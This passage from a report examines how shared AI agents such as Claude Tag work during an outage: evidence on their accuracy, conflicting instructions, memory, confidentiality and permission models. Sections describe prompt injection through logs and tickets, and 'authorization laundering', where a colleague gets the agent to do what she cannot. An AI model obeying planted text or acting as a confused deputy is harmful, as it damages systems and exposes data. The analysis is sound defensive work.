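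The second step, orienting, is working out what the signals mean, and his main example of it is a failure. While a model writes an answer, the servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every new word. If they lose this cache, they must suddenly reprocess many prompts. On a graph, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and later both fall together.

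Whenever Palcuie asked Claude to explain such a graph, it answered that request volume had increased and the team needed more servers. Claude was right about the increase but mistook it for the cause of the problem, when it was a result of losing the cache. More servers might absorb some of the load, but the team would still have to find out why the cache had disappeared.

He corrected this mistake six or seven times. He says a note in the agent's instructions would prevent it for this one pattern, but the agent would still confuse correlation with cause elsewhere. He also worries that a new colleague would believe the explanation, since it looks plausible to someone who hasn't seen this kind of outage. Ben could be misled this way if the agent blamed the failing payments on a rise in traffic that was actually caused by customers retrying.

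Palcuie finds the postmortems that Claude drafts readable, but they also tend to settle on a single root cause when several conditions contributed, and they leave out history that nobody wrote down, such as why the team never tested its backup database. His team now tells Claude to insert a to-do item for a person wherever it is unsure, and no postmortem becomes official until someone has resolved every item.

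This is one engineer's experience, and his talk came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models may make the mistake less often. But the agents in SREGym fixated on the first anomaly they found, and the agent that Huang and colleagues describe fixated on the largest one. In all three cases the agent collected accurate data and then chose the wrong explanation. A responder who checks only whether the agent's graphs and log lines are genuine would miss the error.

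### How strong the evidence is

Zhao and colleagues grade evaluations from E0 to E4 according to what the researchers did. The last column shows where the studies discussed here fall on that scale.

| Grade | What the researchers did | What the result can establish | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Proposed a design without validating it | The design is feasible | None |
| E1 | Tested on public or constructed data, including injected faults | How accurate systems are relative to each other | Clark and colleagues; Cognition's 100%; the benchmark runs by Huang and colleagues |
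| E2 | Tested offline on past production incidents | Accuracy on realistic faults, with the benefit of hindsight | Resolve AI's 49 cases and 178 alerts |
| E3 | Ran a user study, a trial alongside people, or a deployment | People use the system | Palcuie's account; most customer reports |
| E4 | Measured recovery and harm in a controlled comparison in production | Outcomes improved | None |

The E2 rating for Resolve AI is partly a guess. Its press release calls the 49 cases "live", but the company ran each one five times, so it probably used stored data. The release also quotes a Salesforce engineer who says that in a trial the agent closed more than 70% of his team's alerts without waking anyone. His claim counts as E3, and it doesn't show how many of those alerts the agent should have escalated to a person.

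A higher grade doesn't make a study better in every way. Palcuie's anecdotes are graded E3 because he used the agent in real incidents, but SREGym gives a far better estimate of how often an agent is wrong. Replays of real incidents use more realistic faults than SREGym, but they can't test repairs because the agent can't change past events.

Zhao and colleagues also audited 22 language-model systems for running online services. Fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators, and two could change a running system. Twelve had some E3 evidence, but most of it concerned advice or investigation. The audit covers systems with published evaluations and excludes claims found only in marketing. It therefore leaves out commercial agents such as Devin Oncall and provides little evidence of how many companies already let an agent make changes.

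The two systems with write access are Nissist and Stratus, the agent in Clark and colleagues' test. Neither has E4 evidence. A user study tested Nissist with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, but it didn't analyse rollback. Researchers have tested Stratus only on benchmarks. It is designed to leave the system no worse than before if a repair fails, but this holds only if every action can be undone exactly, each action's risk is limited and nothing else changes the system at the same time. The last condition would be hard to meet in the checkout incident, where Ben and Chen can both type commands while the agent works.

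The survey found E4 evidence for only one system, Narya, which predates language-model agents. Narya predicts failures and takes preventive action on virtual machines, and its developers measured the results in production over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to Narya's narrow set of actions, which made the risk and the outcome easy to measure. A team that wants comparable evidence for its own agent would do best to start with one repair, such as restarting a particular service, and compare incidents with and without it.

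### When automatic action breaks even

Suppose the shared agent posts its diagnosis of the checkout incident at 14:24 and proposes a repair. The team could let it act immediately or make it wait for Ben. Acting immediately saves time when the diagnosis is right and costs time when it is wrong. If p is the probability of a right diagnosis, S the minutes saved by acting on a right one and H the minutes added by acting on a wrong one, automatic action breaks even when

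p × S = (1 − p) × H, or S = H × (1 − p) / p.

For illustration, if an agent's diagnosis is right 80% of the time and a wrong repair adds 30 minutes, a right diagnosis must save 30 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 7.5 minutes to break even on time.

Automatic action saves time mostly because the agent doesn't have to wait for a person. If Ben is at his keyboard and needs two minutes to check the proposal, automatic action loses 4.4 minutes on average (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 30). If he is asleep and needs 15 minutes, it saves 6 minutes on average. A team could therefore reasonably give the same agent more authority at night than during the day.

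The threshold depends heavily on accuracy. If a wrong repair loses 30 minutes, the threshold is about 1.6 minutes at 95% accuracy, 20 minutes at 60%, and about 47 minutes at Resolve AI's 38.8% for hard cases. The time lost to a wrong repair matters just as much, and 30 minutes is plausible. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a cloud company who blamed a latency spike on the database because its active sessions had dropped from 391 to 52. Half an hour later, he learned that fixing the database hadn't helped. The cause was an overloaded container.

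That engineer was human, yet the calculation assumes that Ben would reject every wrong proposal. If he caught only half of them, the other half would do the same damage whether or not his approval was required, and the threshold would fall to 3.75 minutes.

The formula also assumes that a correct diagnosis always leads to a working repair and an incorrect one never does. On SREGym, repairs succeeded after 68% to 89% of correct diagnoses and 22% to 62% of incorrect ones. Agents that misdiagnosed the problem often still fixed it because they matched a symptom to a common remedy, or noticed that the errors continued and tried something else. The probability that the repair works should therefore replace p. For an agent with 80% correct diagnoses and Claude Code's repair rates without disturbances (83.6% after a correct diagnosis and 54.1% after an incorrect one), this probability is 0.8 × 0.836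 + 0.2 × 0.541, or about 78%, which raises the threshold to about 8.6 minutes.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst repairs are. Suppose that nine in ten wrong repairs add 30 minutes and the tenth adds 10 hours because it damages stored orders. A wrong repair then adds 87 minutes on average, and a right one must save almost 22. Some actions do damage that can't be measured in minutes, and the calculation isn't useful for them.

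A team can estimate p for its own alerts by letting the agent investigate without acting. Resolve AI describes a trial in which the agent records what it would have done while engineers handle the pages, then takes over only the kinds of alert where its record is good enough. At the 5% significance level, 14 correct decisions in a row would make a true rate below 80% unlikely, and 59 would make a rate below 95% unlikely. A team might collect 59 decisions on a frequent alert within weeks. Krafton, with 24 incidents in about five months, would need about a year even if it counted every kind of incident together, and by then the agent's model and the company's systems would probably have changed.

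## How do several responders share one agent and one context?

An agent's record on past alerts is a good guide to its future performance only if the agent has the relevant information and clear instructions. In a shared channel, both depend on what several people write and where they write it.

At 14:16 in the checkout incident, Ben asks the shared agent to roll back release 42, just as Chen writes that someone must check the database migration first. The previous version of the code may not be able to read records that the migration has already changed, so a rollback could make the incident worse. If both messages are in the agent's thread, the agent has conflicting instructions from two people who each know their own system well.

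### Threads and sessions

In Claude Tag, a person starts a session by mentioning the agent in a message with a task. Later replies in the thread can redirect the work without mentioning the agent again, according to Anthropic's documentation of 8 October 2026. If Ben started the thread to find the cause of the errors, Chen could ask the agent to check the migration too, and Ana could take over the result.

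The session continues for as long as people use the thread, but Claude Tag discards its sandbox a few minutes after the agent finishes a turn. The sandbox is the temporary computer on which the agent runs commands and keeps working files. The conversation survives, along with anything the agent has posted or pushed to a code repository. An agent that has spent ten minutes comparing logs should therefore post its findings in the thread rather than leave them in a sandbox file.

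People correct the agent by posting a new reply. If Ben edits his reply from "roll back" to "prepare a rollback", the agent receives a note with both versions but may not act on the change. If he deletes the reply, the agent gets no notice and keeps the version it has read. Someone reading the thread afterwards would see no request for a rollback, even though the agent was still working on one.

Some channels also have their own session for messages outside any thread. It answers short questions and opens a thread for longer tasks. Until August 2026, a small classifier decided from each message alone whether the agent should respond. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes the replacement, in which the agent considers messages from across the channel together. In the company's example, one engineer posts a theory about a bug, another posts evidence for it,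 and the agent opens an investigation that neither requested. The agent can also pass a message on to work already under way. By Anthropic's own measure, the agent is now about 30% better at judging when to respond.

This could help Chen if the warning about the migration is in the main channel and Ben's request is in a thread. The agent might connect the two, but only if the model treats the warning as relevant. A reply in Ben's thread would more reliably reach the session that is about to act.

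### Memory, instructions and scheduled work

Several kinds of shared text outlast a session. Claude Tag keeps notes for each channel, such as who owns a service or what the team decided, and separate notes for the workspace (the company's whole Slack installation). According to Anthropic's documentation of 24 November, people can ask the agent to save something, and the agent also saves facts on its own. The table shows who may write each kind of text. An Owner is a top-level administrator of the company's Claude account.

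| Shared text | Who may write it | Where the agent uses it | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread | Anyone in the channel | That thread's session | 8 October 2026 |
| Channel notes | Anyone in the channel, and the agent | That channel | 24 November 2026 |
| Workspace notes | The agent, while working in a public channel | Every channel in the workspace | 24 November 2026 |
| Channel instructions | Channel members, unless an administrator restricts this | New sessions in that channel | 14 July 2026 |
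| Wider instructions | An Owner or a delegated administrator | Sessions in the chosen workspace or organisation | 14 November 2026 |
| Scheduled tasks | Anyone in the channel | The channel where someone set them up | 3 December 2026 |

Channel instructions take priority over notes, as Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* explains, but they apply only to sessions that start after someone saves them. If Ana added "never roll back without my approval" to the channel instructions at 14:16, the agent in Ben's thread would still follow the old instructions, so she would have to write the rule in that thread as well.

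The notes work best for short, stable facts, because long entries crowd out the rest. A running account of an incident belongs in the thread, and a long runbook in a repository the agent can read. The agent can look back at earlier sessions in the channel, but it can't search their full text, so the person who asks has to name a period or a topic.

Scheduled tasks, which Anthropic calls routines, are shared in the same way. Ben could ask the agent to post the checkout error rate every hour, and Dee could change or disable that task later. According to Anthropic's documentation of 24 June, a routine keeps running if its creator leaves the company but stops if someone removes the creator from the channel. A team that removes people from the channel after a shift could therefore switch off a check that the next shift relies on.

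Slack's own AI features use only the Slack data that the person asking can access at that moment, so a summary contains nothing that person couldn't have read in Slack. Two responders who ask the same question can therefore get different answers. If Ana belongs to a private channel about fraud and Dee doesn't, only Ana's summary could mention what people wrote there.

Claude Tag gives everyone in the channel the same context. This suits an incident better in one respect, because Chen can spot the agent's mistake in the same answer that Ben is reading. But the answer may also contain information that some people in the channel could not have looked up themselves.

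### What the agent has not read

Two threads in one channel are separate sessions, each with its own sandbox. A session can read the channel's history, including pinned messages, but it doesn't automatically receive another session's unposted work. If the agent in one thread has ruled out the payment provider and nobody has posted that result, an agent in another thread may investigate the provider again.

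The agent also misses private messages and anything people only say aloud. If Ana and Chen agree by phone to wait, Ben's written request is still the latest instruction in the thread. Automatic call summaries like Datadog's would help, but the agent would still miss anything said since the last summary.

When someone first mentions Claude partway through a thread, it may not receive the whole thread. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, in the copy of 14 July, gave the limit as the first 50 messages, so the newest ones could be missing. The October copy mentions only a window of messages, without a number, and still advises people to repeat anything critical. In both versions, the window leaves out replies from other bots. Monitoring tools often post as bots, so Claude may not see their latest readings in an incident thread and would then have to query the monitoring system itself.

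Message volume also limits what the agent can read. It stops reading a channel's top-level messages once about 100 have arrived since it last posted there, until someone mentions it again. A thread can also grow too long for the agent to process. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide of 22 November, retrying in that thread can't work, and the team has to start a new one, perhaps with a summary of the old one. During a long outage, it is better to write that summary before the thread reaches the limit, so that nobody has to write it in a hurry.

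According to the same guide, the most common wrong answer in Slack is an incomplete one. The agent queries only one source or date range and reports the result as if it were complete. Anthropic recommends asking the agent which channels it searched or what query it ran.

These gaps matter most to people who join late. Suppose Ana tells Ben and Chen on a call at 14:17 to hold the rollback, and nobody writes it down. Dee has been on the phone with customers, and at 14:20 she asks the agent for a summary. It replies that release 42 caused the errors, that Ben has asked for a rollback and that payments should recover once it is done. This fits everything in the thread, so Dee might tell customers to try again in five minutes, even though the cause is still Ben's guess and the rollback is on hold.

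A team can make this mistake less likely by keeping observed facts, hypotheses and decisions separate in writing. At 14:17, the list for the checkout incident might look like this:

| Kind | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Release 42 and its database migration went live at 14:02 | Deployment history |
| Fact | The checkout error rate rose from 0.3% to 6% by 14:10 | Monitoring |
| Hypothesis | The new code is causing the errors | Ben, not yet tested |
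| Hypothesis | The previous version can't read the migrated records | Chen, checking now |
| Decision | No rollback until Chen has finished checking | Ana, 14:17 |

With this list in the thread, the agent is less likely to report Ben's guess as a finding, and Dee can see that recovery depends on Chen's check. Each update should be a new, timestamped reply, because the agent may ignore an edit. Pinning a copy in the channel lets other sessions find it. The list also survives if someone uses the !restart command. According to Anthropic's documentation of 3 December, a restarted session rereads the thread but loses everything else in the old session's context.

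The agent can draft the list, but a person should confirm the decisions and check that no untested hypothesis is listed as fact. Palcuie found that Claude tends to settle on a single cause when it writes postmortems, and an agent could do the same with less evidence when it summarizes an ongoing incident.

### Who decides when instructions conflict?

The simplest rule is that the agent follows the latest instruction. An ordinary Claude Tag thread comes close to this, since anyone can redirect the session at any time. If Chen's message arrives a second after Ben's, the agent may wait, but if the order is reversed, it may start the rollback. The outcome would then depend on who types faster. But Claude Tag doesn't strictly enforce the rule. The model interprets the whole thread, so it might detect the conflict and ask for clarification, or it might treat Chen's message as a comment and continue.

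Under a second rule, only the requester can direct the agent. Claude Tag works this way when a task uses someone's personal connectors, the tools linked to that person's own Claude account. According to Anthropic's documentation of 2 December, other people's requests in the thread can't use those connectors. Their messages reach the agent as information about the task, and Anthropic designed the agent not to let them redirect it. If Ben's rollback ran this way, the agent could consider Chen's warning, but only Ben could change the instruction to call off the rollback. This protects Ben's accounts from his colleagues, but in an incident the requester may be the one who lacks a crucial fact.

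People on incident teams already follow a different rule, that the incident commander decides. Anthropic's documentation on steering and access describes no setting that gives one person this role for one incident. The nearest control, available on the company's Enterprise plan, restricts by role who can direct the agent. When an excluded member replies in a thread that a permitted member started, the agent can read the reply as context but doesn't act on it, according to Anthropic's documentation of 14 November. The exclusion applies everywhere the agent works, so to make Ana the only person who could direct it, an administrator would have to exclude Ben and Chen in every other channel too.

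A team can still adopt the commander rule as a convention. It could write in the channel instructions that the agent must not change production until the commander agrees, and name the commander in a pinned message. The model may follow that instruction nearly every time, but nothing forces it to. Anthropic similarly calls the instructions in a code repository "guidance" and a required check before merging "a gate". *Securing Claude Tag*, a guide from the security company Pluto Security, also warns that instructions in a prompt are not an enforced guardrail. By default, any channel member can edit the channel instructions, so the team would want an administrator to restrict that. A dependable version of the rule needs an approval step in the system that carries out the rollback.

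The three rules don't have to apply to everything. Anyone can be allowed to add a question to the investigation, since an unnecessary query wastes only a few minutes. For changes to production, a sensible convention is that anyone may ask for a pause but only the commander may tell the agent to proceed. Pauses have a downside too, because at a 6% error rate customers keep failing to pay while Chen checks. But if a rollback damages stored orders, the team may not be able to recover them quickly.

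Under this convention, Chen's objection is enough to stop the rollback. Ana confirms the pause in the thread at 14:17, unlike in the version of events that misled Dee. She also asks the agent to list the database tables the migration changed, so that Chen has less to look up.

### Text that the agent mistakes for an instruction

During an incident, an agent reads log lines, tickets, code comments and web pages as evidence, and some of this text may be worded as an instruction. A language model also receives its instructions as text, so it can confuse the two. Deliberately planting such text is called prompt injection. The same confusion can arise by accident. For example, an old ticket might contain "restart the database before trying again", which was good advice for a different fault.

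Anthropic designed Claude to treat what it reads as material to weigh, not as commands to follow, but this describes the company's intention without giving a failure rate. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* provides some outside evidence. It reports that the agent refused every injected instruction in the firm's tests, which used Slack messages, GitHub issues, documents in a code repository and other routes. This is encouraging, but the tests can't rule out an injection that would succeed, and the result may not hold for a later model.

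Evidence and instructions are harder to tell apart in a shared thread. In an ordinary channel task, a colleague's reply is a legitimate instruction, so the agent can't ignore everything the requester didn't write. If Ben pastes 40 lines of log output into the thread, evidence and instructions arrive in the same message. He can introduce the lines as log output for analysis, which makes the agent more likely to treat them as evidence but doesn't guarantee it.

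Pluto Security's hardening guide therefore treats everything the agent reads as untrusted and relies mostly on configuration. The company decides who can use the agent, what it can reach, where it can send data and what to monitor. These limits hold even when the model misreads something, so a planted comment can't get the agent to damage a database it has no means of changing.

Memory can carry a mistake into later incidents. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that every rise in checkout errors after a release calls for an immediate rollback, and saves this in the channel notes. At the next incident, a new session would read the note without the logs that might have contradicted it. If the note were saved for the whole workspace instead, it would also reach teams that have never heard of the checkout incident. Restarting the session wouldn't remove the note, because it is stored separately.

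Malhotra's lessons.md has the same weakness, though GitHub keeps its history. In a Claude Tag channel, anyone can add or correct a note by asking the agent, so mistakes are as easy to introduce as they are to fix once somebody notices them.

Anthropic suggests asking the agent to list what it remembers, correcting what is wrong, and scheduling a weekly review that removes outdated entries. The review should catch a note about a service that no longer exists, but it is less likely to catch one that is current, plausible and false, because the agent is reviewing its own notes. After the postmortem, a responder should read the notes from the incident. Recording the date and incident with each note would also help later readers go back to the evidence.

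### Private incidents

Some incidents are confidential, at least at first. If the team suspected that the checkout errors had exposed customers' addresses, Ana would probably move the discussion to a private channel. The agent can work there and use the workspace notes, but whatever it saves goes into the private channel's own notes. It can't read the private channel from anywhere else, even if it is a member, and workspace search excludes private channels. The command that continues a thread in another channel works only in public channels.

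Making an existing public channel private is riskier. Incident channels often start out public, before anyone knows that the matter is sensitive. If Ana then makes the channel private, any workspace notes the agent saved earlier remain available in every channel until an Owner finds and deletes them.

Making a private channel public can also reveal information. According to the July copy of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, new sessions stopped reading a private channel's notes once the channel became public. Under the November rules, the notes stay with the channel and the agent keeps using them. A team that plans to open its incident channel to the whole company after the postmortem should clear out the notes first, since anyone in the channel can ask what they contain.

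Even in a private channel, members may have different access rights. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that when the agent answers one person in a shared channel, everyone there can read the answer, including people who couldn't see that information in the source system. If Chen asks the agent for sample orders to test the migration, Dee could see customer records that she can't open herself. The association recommends sending sensitive answers only to the requester or checking first who is in the channel. Chen could also ask for a count of affected orders instead of the orders themselves.

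Claude Tag automatically checks results from personal connectors for sensitive content, such as passwords, personal identifiers and security incidents, and holds back anything it flags until the requester has reviewed it. Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee", and it doesn't consider whether the other people in the channel have the same access as the requester. For a confidential incident, the requester can choose to review every result from a personal connector before the agent posts it.

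By default, the agent doesn't work in a channel that includes a Slack guest, so inviting an outside consultant during an incident could leave the other responders without the agent. An administrator can allow it to continue with only the access set directly on that channel. It then has no memory, not even the channel's own notes, and a thread that began before the guest arrived starts again with the reduced access. A team that expects to need outside help should choose this setting in advance.

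Deleting a Slack message doesn't make its contents confidential again. Once the agent has read a customer's address that Ben pasted into the thread, the address stays in the session's transcript even if Ben deletes the message a minute later. Anthropic's documentation of 14 November says there is no automatic retention period during the beta and no control for deleting one thread's transcript. To remove the address, the company would have to delete the data for the channel or the whole workspace, or ask Anthropic for help.

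The team will eventually have to update people outside the private channel. Claude Tag can post in public channels it belongs to, but it adds a line to each of these posts naming where the request came from. If that line included a private channel name such as "address-leak", it would reveal the secret even if the summary were harmless. The team is safer having the agent draft the update in the private channel and a person check and post it. That person should compare the draft with the list of facts and decisions, and remove any hypothesis the team isn't ready to make public.

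## Whose permissions should a shared agent use?

Making a channel private changes who can read the agent's answers. In Claude Tag it can also change what the agent can do, because administrators can set its access separately for each channel. Rootly's agent instead checks the rights of whoever is asking. At 14:18 in the checkout incident, the rollback is on hold and Dee has angry customers on the phone. She can type "roll back release 42", just as Ben can. Whether the agent has permission to do it for her depends on whether the team's product uses the channel's access or her own rights.

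### Three permission models

An agent that acts as the requester can do only what that person may do. According to Rootly's documentation of 22 November 2026, someone who can't open a private incident in the web application can't get the agent to describe it in Slack either. If a person's role doesn't allow paging, the agent won't page anyone for them. Slack's GitHub integration also runs each command typed in a channel with the GitHub authorization of the person who typed it, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026). Tenable is a security company and a partner of Anthropic.

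The best argument for this model is that nobody can use the agent to do something they don't have permission to do themselves. The company's existing permissions and access reviews also cover the agent, and when someone leaves, closing their accounts stops the agent from acting for them.

But the model needs a requester whose rights the agent can borrow. If Ben set up an hourly check of the error rate, it would have to run on his stored login while he slept. Borrowed rights can also be much broader than the task. If Chen asks for one query and the agent mistakes a log line for an instruction, it can act on that instruction with all of Chen's database permissions.

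Rootly applies the requester's permissions to its own data and actions, but its connectors don't always do the same. When the agent reads code through a connection to Devin, for example, it uses a service user's repository access, whoever is asking. A team that chose Rootly for its per-person permissions would have to check which permissions each connector uses.

Claude Tag has its own account in each connected system. An administrator puts credentials, code repositories and instructions in a bundle and attaches it to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. According to Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access*, in the copy of 24 November, a channel gets the bundles from all three levels.

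Channel-based access suits the way an incident team works. Ana can rerun Ben's query and get the same result, and a scheduled check has the same access at 3 a.m. as at noon. An administrator can give the agent a read-only key for the data warehouse in a general channel and a key with write access in the data team's private one, so the agent can write only where an administrator decided it should. If something goes wrong, revoking the agent's identity ends its access everywhere that identity was used, without a search through dozens of personal accounts. Tenable adds that channel-based access limits powerful users, who can't bring their own privileges into the channel.

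A combined model allows an action only if both the channel and the requester have permission for it. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it planned such a check for organizations with complex clearance rules. Under this model, Dee could not get a rollback by asking the agent for one, and the agent could not use Chen's broad database rights beyond what the channel allowed. Tenable reports that organizations will be able to choose either this check or the requester's identity alone for a particular channel.

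The combined check doesn't seem to have shipped. Anthropic's documentation of 1 December still states that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked". Anthropic's *Release notes* don't list the check in entries up to 12 November, but this is weak evidence because they also omit personal connectors in channels, which did ship. An entry of 5 November mentions unspecified "additional access controls" for Enterprise customers.

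The closest existing product may be Rootly's Private Agent, which reaches services inside a customer's network. Its permissions depend on both the requester's Rootly role and a policy set for the agent. In November it was in early preview for approved customers.

### Twelve requests in the checkout incident

Suppose that Ana can read the logs but can't deploy anything. Ben can read the logs and roll back the checkout service. Chen can read the logs and write to the database. Dee has none of these rights. The administrator has given the agent in the incident channel access to the logs and the deployment tool, but not to the database. If all four people ask for all three actions, the agent would have permission to act for these people:

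| Request | Agent acts as the requester | Agent uses the channel's access | Both must allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the logs | Ana, Ben, Chen | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dee | Ana, Ben, Chen |
| Roll back release 42 | Ben | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dee | Ben |
| Write to the database | Chen | Nobody | Nobody |

The agent could carry out five of the twelve requests with the requester's permissions, eight with the channel's, and four if both had to allow the request.

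With channel access, the worst result is Dee's rollback. She knows nothing about the migration, but the deployment tool would accept the agent's request because the agent's account has permission to make it. Channel access works well for her log query, though. Dee needs to know how many payments have failed since 14:02, and a count would help her answer customers without exposing anyone's details. Under the combined model, she couldn't get even the count unless somebody had given support staff permission to see only totals.

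If the agent acts with the requester's permissions, the database write is the main worry. The administrator left the database out of the channel's access, perhaps because nobody had tested the agent on it, but that decision has no effect when the agent uses Chen's permissions. The agent could change any table that Chen can, including tables unrelated to checkout.

The combined model is the strictest, so one person's absence can keep the agent from acting. If Ben loses his connection, the agent can't roll back the release for anyone, even after Ana has decided that it should. She would have to find another engineer with Ben's rights or give someone temporary access.

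None of the permission models would have stopped Ben's request at 14:16, because he and the agent both had the right to roll back the service. The migration made the rollback dangerous, and that kind of risk doesn't appear in a list of permissions. A team therefore also needs to decide which permitted actions should wait for approval.

A shared thread also makes the requester hard to identify. Suppose Ben, who has permission to run rollbacks, asks the agent to prepare one, and Dee, who doesn't have permission, replies, "Yes, please do it now." A product that checks the requester's permissions has to decide whose message caused the action. The safe choice is to check the person whose message moved the agent from preparing to acting. Here that is Dee, so the agent would refuse.

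### Getting a colleague's access by asking the agent

Security companies quickly objected to the channel-based model. In *Claude Tag*, Dern (2026) summarizes the problem as "A Slack invite is now an access grant" and describes a private channel for the launch of a billing feature, where the agent can query a data warehouse and read the checkout service's code. A marketer who joins to help with the launch was never given access to either, but she can ask the agent how many enterprise accounts signed up last week and get the answer. She could also ask it to read out any passwords that engineers had left in the code. The access remains after the launch, even though the channel has gone quiet.

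Akash, in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls this "authorization laundering" and gives an example much like Dee's, in which a product manager triggers a rollback she could not run herself. Security engineers call the general problem the confused deputy. A program with more authority than its user can be led to use that authority on the user's behalf.

Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* adds that the access model moves too many access decisions into the AI product from the identity systems where a company normally makes them. All three critics have a commercial interest in the subject. Dern works for Oasis Security, which issues short-lived credentials to agents; Akash writes for Akto, which checks agents' actions as they happen; and Curity makes identity software. But they describe the access model accurately. Anthropic itself states that a member without access to a repository can ask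 Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow that, and calls this unusual but necessary.

Tenable raises the objection in more measured terms. It compares Claude Tag to deployment bots and other automations that already run on shared accounts, and confirms that a Slack user's request is not tied to that user's own rights in the connected service. Channel membership has therefore become a form of access control. Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic on 30 June, a week after the product launched. Anthropic explained the model in a reply the same day, and later passed Tenable's comments about the setup process to its product team.

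Giving an agent a deployment key permits more than adding a rollback command to a deployment bot, even if both use the same account. A typical bot has a few fixed commands, which the team understood when it installed the bot. An agent can combine any actions its credentials allow, in response to a request that nobody anticipated.

Anthropic's first defence is that administrators can predict what the agent is able to do in a channel without knowing who will ask. This helps during an incident, when a query that works for Ben and fails for Ana would waste time. It also makes the setup easier to test, since one person's test shows what everyone will get. But an administrator who can predict that Dee will be able to roll back the service may still not want her to.

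Its second defence is that a shared channel can't expose someone's private documents, because the agent doesn't use personal accounts. That depends on which account the administrator connects. Tenable found that for services such as Google Drive, the bundle reuses the authorization of the administrator who connected them, so an administrator who connects their own account gives the whole channel access to whatever they can open. Anthropic warns against this and tells administrators to create a dedicated account for Claude.

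The third and most important defence is Anthropic's suggestion that administrators limit each channel's access to what its least-privileged member may have. If they do this perfectly, the objection no longer applies, because nobody can get anything through the agent that they couldn't get themselves. The combined model, which allows only what both the channel and the requester are permitted to do, would then add nothing, because every member would already have all the permissions the channel has.

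In the checkout channel, though, Dee is the least-privileged member, and she has none of the three rights. Under the rule, the agent could not read the logs or roll back the service. To be useful in an incident, an agent needs access that some people in the channel lack, because an incident channel is meant to bring together people with different jobs.

The rule also has to hold when a channel's membership changes. In most Slack workspaces anyone can join a public channel, so a new member could have fewer privileges than any current one. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels. But the June announcement also recommends generous access from the start, which teams can reduce later. A company that starts with generous access is unlikely to restrict its powerful credentials to private channels.

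An administrator can write a rule that attaches a bundle to every channel whose name starts with "inc-", and the agent then joins each new public incident channel automatically. This saves time during an incident, but Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can also bring it under the rule. If the bundle included the deployment key, an employee could get rollback access by adding "inc-" to the start of an unrelated channel's name. A bundle attached by such a rule should probably contain only read access.

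A channel shared with another company needs even more care because, if an administrator has turned the agent on there, people from the other company can use the connectors attached directly to the channel, including any attached before the companies shared it. A shop that invites its hosting provider into the incident channel should first check what those connectors would let the provider's staff do.

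Tenable recommends reviewing channel membership together with the agent's access, logging invitations and letting only named administrators add people to sensitive channels. These controls are sensible for a finance channel, but during an outage responders need to bring in a database expert within a minute or two, and an approval step for each invitation would slow them down.

Most teams would probably do better with two channels. The wide incident channel has an agent that can read monitoring data and logs, with customer details removed, and anyone who can help may join. A small private channel has the agent that can change production, and its only members are people who could make those changes themselves. Dee can then ask her questions without being able to start a rollback. Ana can't deploy, so she would also be outside the private channel and would give her decisions to Ben. However,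 the two agent sessions don't automatically share their findings, so someone has to relay conclusions between them.

The objection is strongest for write access, because Dee can damage orders by starting a rollback. If she only reads an error count she shouldn't see, the harm is usually tolerable, although reading a customer's address is more serious. Until the combined check arrives, administrators should follow Akash's advice and set up access as if there were no such check. For a rollback, the deployment tool or the channel's membership has to keep Dee out, because the agent's own permissions won't.

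### Personal connectors in a shared channel

Anthropic's June announcement said the agent used its own accounts in channels and a person's accounts only in direct messages. But by 10 September, according to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, some organizations could let Claude use a member's own connectors for that member's tasks in a channel. By 2 December, the feature was on for every organization on the Team plan.

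When a task needs one of the requester's own tools, the agent shows a prompt that only the requester can see. They can refuse the work, allow it, or allow it with a review of each result. They can also save an approval for future tasks in every channel. If they approve, the agent works with their permissions, and Anthropic records its actions under their name. Scheduled tasks never use personal connectors.

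In the checkout incident, Chen might have a personal connector to the database. If Chen asked the agent to correct some records and allowed it to use the connector, the agent could make the change even though the channel has no database access. Chen's name would then move into the middle column of the table.

Personal connectors thus do nearly the opposite of the combined check that Anthropic announced, which would allow only what both the channel and the requester may do. A personal connector adds the requester's access to the channel's, so a task can reach more than either alone would allow. Consent prevents colleagues from using someone's account without permission, but it does not prevent Dee's rollback, which uses the channel's access and needs no personal connector.

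The consent also offers less protection during an outage, because someone who saved their approval earlier won't see the prompt if they mention the agent by name. An administrator can't turn the feature off for the whole organization, but can restrict individual connectors. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can also require the requester to review every result before the agent posts it in the channel. A database write would already have taken place by then, so reviewing results doesn't replace approving actions.

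In incident work, a saved approval is reasonable for a calendar but much less so for a production database. Chen would do better to leave the database out of the personal connectors and either type the command or grant the agent temporary access.

### How the agent uses a key it never sees

The other system requires proof of identity, whichever account the agent uses. The simplest method is to store a password or an API key (a long secret string that identifies a program) where the agent runs its commands. But an attacker could then plant an instruction that gets the agent to print the password or key in the channel or send it to an outside server.

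Claude Tag keeps the key elsewhere. Suppose Ben asks the agent for the checkout service's error logs. Anthropic's documentation describes what happens next:

1. The agent starts work in its sandbox and writes a request to the monitoring service. The request contains no key, because the sandbox has none.
2. The request reaches the Agent Proxy, which sits between the sandbox and the outside network and compares the destination with the channel's rules, its list of allowed domains and the network setting of its environment. If none of them allows the destination, the proxy blocks the request and the agent names the blocked address in the thread.
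3. If the destination is allowed, the proxy takes the matching key from a separate store and attaches it to the request.
4. The monitoring service checks the key and sends back the logs, which the agent uses in its answer.

By default, a new environment can reach a published list of sites where developers download software. To block all of these sites, an administrator has to choose a stricter setting. Requests to GitHub go through a separate proxy. Web searches run on Anthropic's servers, so the channel's network rules don't apply to them, but the agent can open a search result only if its address is allowed.

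The proxy carries only web traffic (HTTP and HTTPS). It can't carry SSH, which engineers use to log in to servers, or the protocols that programs normally use to connect to databases, so the agent couldn't reach the checkout database in the usual way even if an administrator allowed it as a destination. The team would have to put a web service in front of the database, and could then restrict that service to a few safe operations.

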